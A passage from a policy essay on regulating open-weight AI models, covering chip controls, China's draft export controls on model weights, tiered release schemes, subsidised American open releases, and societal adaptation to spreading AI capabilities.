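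The episode also gave foreign customers a reason to prefer models that the US government can't switch off. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that month that sudden cut-offs would damage both American AI companies and the economies that rely on them. Heavy use of controls on hosted models may therefore help open ones spread.

Khawam maintains that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The clearest is the supply of chips, because a developer needs many of them to train a model and the weights don't exist until training is over. Amodei agrees and adds that smuggling undermines the existing controls. ChinaTalk confirms that Chinese developers remain short of computing power, but they have still released models a few months behind the best American ones, so chip controls are better seen as a way to lengthen that lag than to stop open-weight models. Officials and developers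 can also act when someone uses thousands of accounts to distil a hosted model, while its developer still controls access. Neither method affects weights already in circulation.

### Is China limiting open releases?

The strongest open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, so Beijing's decisions matter more than most of the American proposals. In July 2026 the signals about Beijing's position conflicted. President Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai to encourage open source but also warned about AI's rapid advance, according to The Wire China (2026). Nine days earlier, Reuters had reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about curbing foreign access to their best models. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, reports that the options went as far as forbidding public release.

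In August, Cheung and Wang (2026) concluded in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that Chinese officials were moving towards a tiered system. Under this system, developers could release basic models freely, the most advanced models would need a security review, and the most sensitive would stay in China.

China's Commerce Ministry published draft export controls on 16 October. They cover the weights and other core technology of any large model that meets one of three tests: training that used at least 10²⁶ operations, at least 2 trillion weights, or a place among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage and safety. ChinaTalk finds that no published Chinese model meets the first test and that four meet the second, including Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 has too few weights for the second test, so the draft would cover it only under the vague third test or under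 separate items on cyber attack. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of certain technology for generating malicious code and require licences for some AI tools that find software flaws. It is unclear whether these rules would apply to a general-purpose model with those skills.

How a covered model leaves China matters a good deal under the draft:

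| Route abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Foreigners use the model through a website, app or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| The developer runs it on its own servers abroad | May qualify for an automatic licence |
| The developer lets a foreign company run it | Counts as an export and needs a licence |
| The developer publishes new weights | Eligible for an automatic licence as open-source development |
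| The weights are already public | Outside the controls |

The first row comes from a state-affiliated account quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The next two rows come from The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports the ministry's promise that open-source projects will be able to proceed once they register.

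A duty to register exports took effect immediately. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) explains that this duty already applies to licensing model weights abroad, but companies can't yet rely on the promised exemptions. The developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases by 22 October. The export controls were still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

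China hasn't stopped open releases, but as Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Beijing is making clear that it can. CNAS, in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, likewise treated the draft as a sign of a potential shift. Some companies have acted without waiting for the law. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson reported in November that Alibaba had released its newest flagship Qwen without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber skills of their latest models. It is not yet known how well those reductions survive fine-tuning.

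The same article mentions CrowdStrike's finding that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. This links an open-weight model to real attacks more directly than anything that emerged from the Black October incidents. However, the hackers may have used the model on DeepSeek's own servers rather than downloading its weights.

The ministry justifies the controls by warning that "non-state actors or malicious entities" could acquire tools for attacking critical systems, a concern similar to the argument about unknown capabilities. ChinaTalk thinks the controls are also meant to protect Chinese intellectual property. An automatic licence is a weak safeguard against misuse if nobody tests the model first.

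The draft could also hasten some of the irreversible releases it is meant to address. Published technology falls outside the controls, so a developer with a model above the threshold has a reason to release it before the rule becomes final. Any advance notice of restrictions would have the same flaw.

### Release in tiers

Most proposals for regulating open weights without banning them sort models by risk. Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be managed, and to offer more restricted access to the rest. They note that one company may freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

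Toh and Jain's more detailed proposal has three tiers. The lowest, for learning, would consist of deliberately limited models with open weights. The middle tier would serve research and business, and users would have to register and accept more controls as capability rises. The top tier would have no public weights, and only vetted organisations could use its models, through a service that records what they do. An independent body would rate each model by its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its intended use and proven safety. The highest of these ratings would decide the tier, so a developer couldn't get a powerful model into the lowest tier by calling it educational.

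This scheme addresses availability directly and keeps the benefits of openness where the danger is small. But it depends on assigning each model the right tier the first time. A model placed in the lowest tier could later improve as much as GLM-5 did, and the rating body couldn't move copies already released to a higher tier.

Toh and Jain argue that testing a base model provides little information about its derivatives. This is true of derivatives with new skills, but not of the many that have only been modified to stop refusing requests.

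Registered downloads, which they allow for part of the middle tier, can also leak. Suppose 5,000 organisations hold the weights and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 39 percent. These figures are invented, but Meta's restricted release of LLaMA leaked after about a week. Registration is suitable only for models whose leak would be tolerable, and a model that would be dangerous in public should stay on servers.

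In the United States, a rule that required permission to publish might also be unconstitutional. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections.

The strongest objection is that tiers bind only developers in countries that adopt them. If American models stay in the top tier while a Chinese developer publishes an equivalent, attackers will download the Chinese one, and American researchers and small companies will lose access to the American model without making anyone safer.

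### Scheduled releases in return for legal protection

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank in New York, starts from that objection and proposes a trade. Leading American developers want a safe harbour from antitrust law, meaning a promise that regulators won't treat their cooperation against security threats as illegal collusion. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, provided each model first passed an independent risk evaluation.

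American open releases are irregular, so companies can't plan around them. According to the institute, Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5 percent for American ones. If more businesses built on tested American models, fewer would be exposed to the insecure code that CrowdStrike found, or to faults like Qwen's upload attempt.

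For a similar purpose, Hedlin (2026) proposes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the federal government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety, and pay only on delivery. He also expects that the two countries would find it easier to agree on safety rules if both published advanced models, because each would be giving up something comparable.

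These plans could improve the models that ordinary users download. They do little about attackers, who will choose whichever model is most useful to them and can still get a more dangerous Chinese model when a safer American one exists. The plans accept that open models are widely available and would make them more so. Their main contribution is the independent evaluation, which reveals more about models that developers currently release at their own discretion.

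A model would also have to be strong enough to compete with the Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and of no use to rivals trying to copy the developer's best work. The Manhattan Institute believes that some models could meet all three conditions but admits that the range is narrow. It will shrink further if Chinese developers publish models with dangerous skills, since an American model that lacks those skills may also be worse at ordinary programming. Evaluators would then be under pressure from a deadline, a waiting industry and foreign competition to pass a model they would otherwise fail.

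### Adapting during the lag

Other proposals assume that capable models will spread. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue that measures aimed at developers become less feasible as more people can build a given model, and that society should also reduce the harm done by a given level of AI capability. They distinguish between preventing harmful use, stopping it from causing damage, and limiting the damage afterwards. For a software flaw, these might mean prosecuting criminals who sell attacks, installing the fix, and keeping backups.

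Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, made a related argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The first developer to reach a new capability spends a great deal, but the cost then drops quickly. If, hypothetically, the cost fell by two-thirds every year, a capability that first cost $100 million would cost about $1.2 million four years later. A government that wanted to keep the capability scarce would have to monitor a few large companies at first and thousands of small ones later, using increasingly intrusive powers. Toner recommends using the time before a capability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare for it.

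Adaptation aims to make harm from AI models less severe. It needs no agreement with China, and it also protects people from hosted models that are stolen or misused. It combines easily with the other measures. Chip controls can give defenders more time to prepare, and tests of hosted models show them which capabilities to prepare for. Project Glasswing is the best example of adaptation so far.

As PHP2Shell showed, finding flaws is only the first step. They must then be fixed and the fixes installed. Governments would have to pay for much of this work in advance, and as Alexander observes, they dislike preparing for disasters. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* says that resilient institutions must adapt to widely available AI, but deciding to adapt isn't enough for a village clinic with one old server.

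The strongest objection is that a buffer helps only against dangers that people can notice and counter before it ends. If nobody finds a capability while the model is still hosted, defenders don't know what to prepare for. A lag of months is also too short to prepare a vaccine, so adaptation to biological threats has to rely on defences that work without knowing the pathogen, such as cleaner indoor air, stocks of protective equipment, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Governments can start on all of these now, without waiting until someone finds a dangerous capability in a model.
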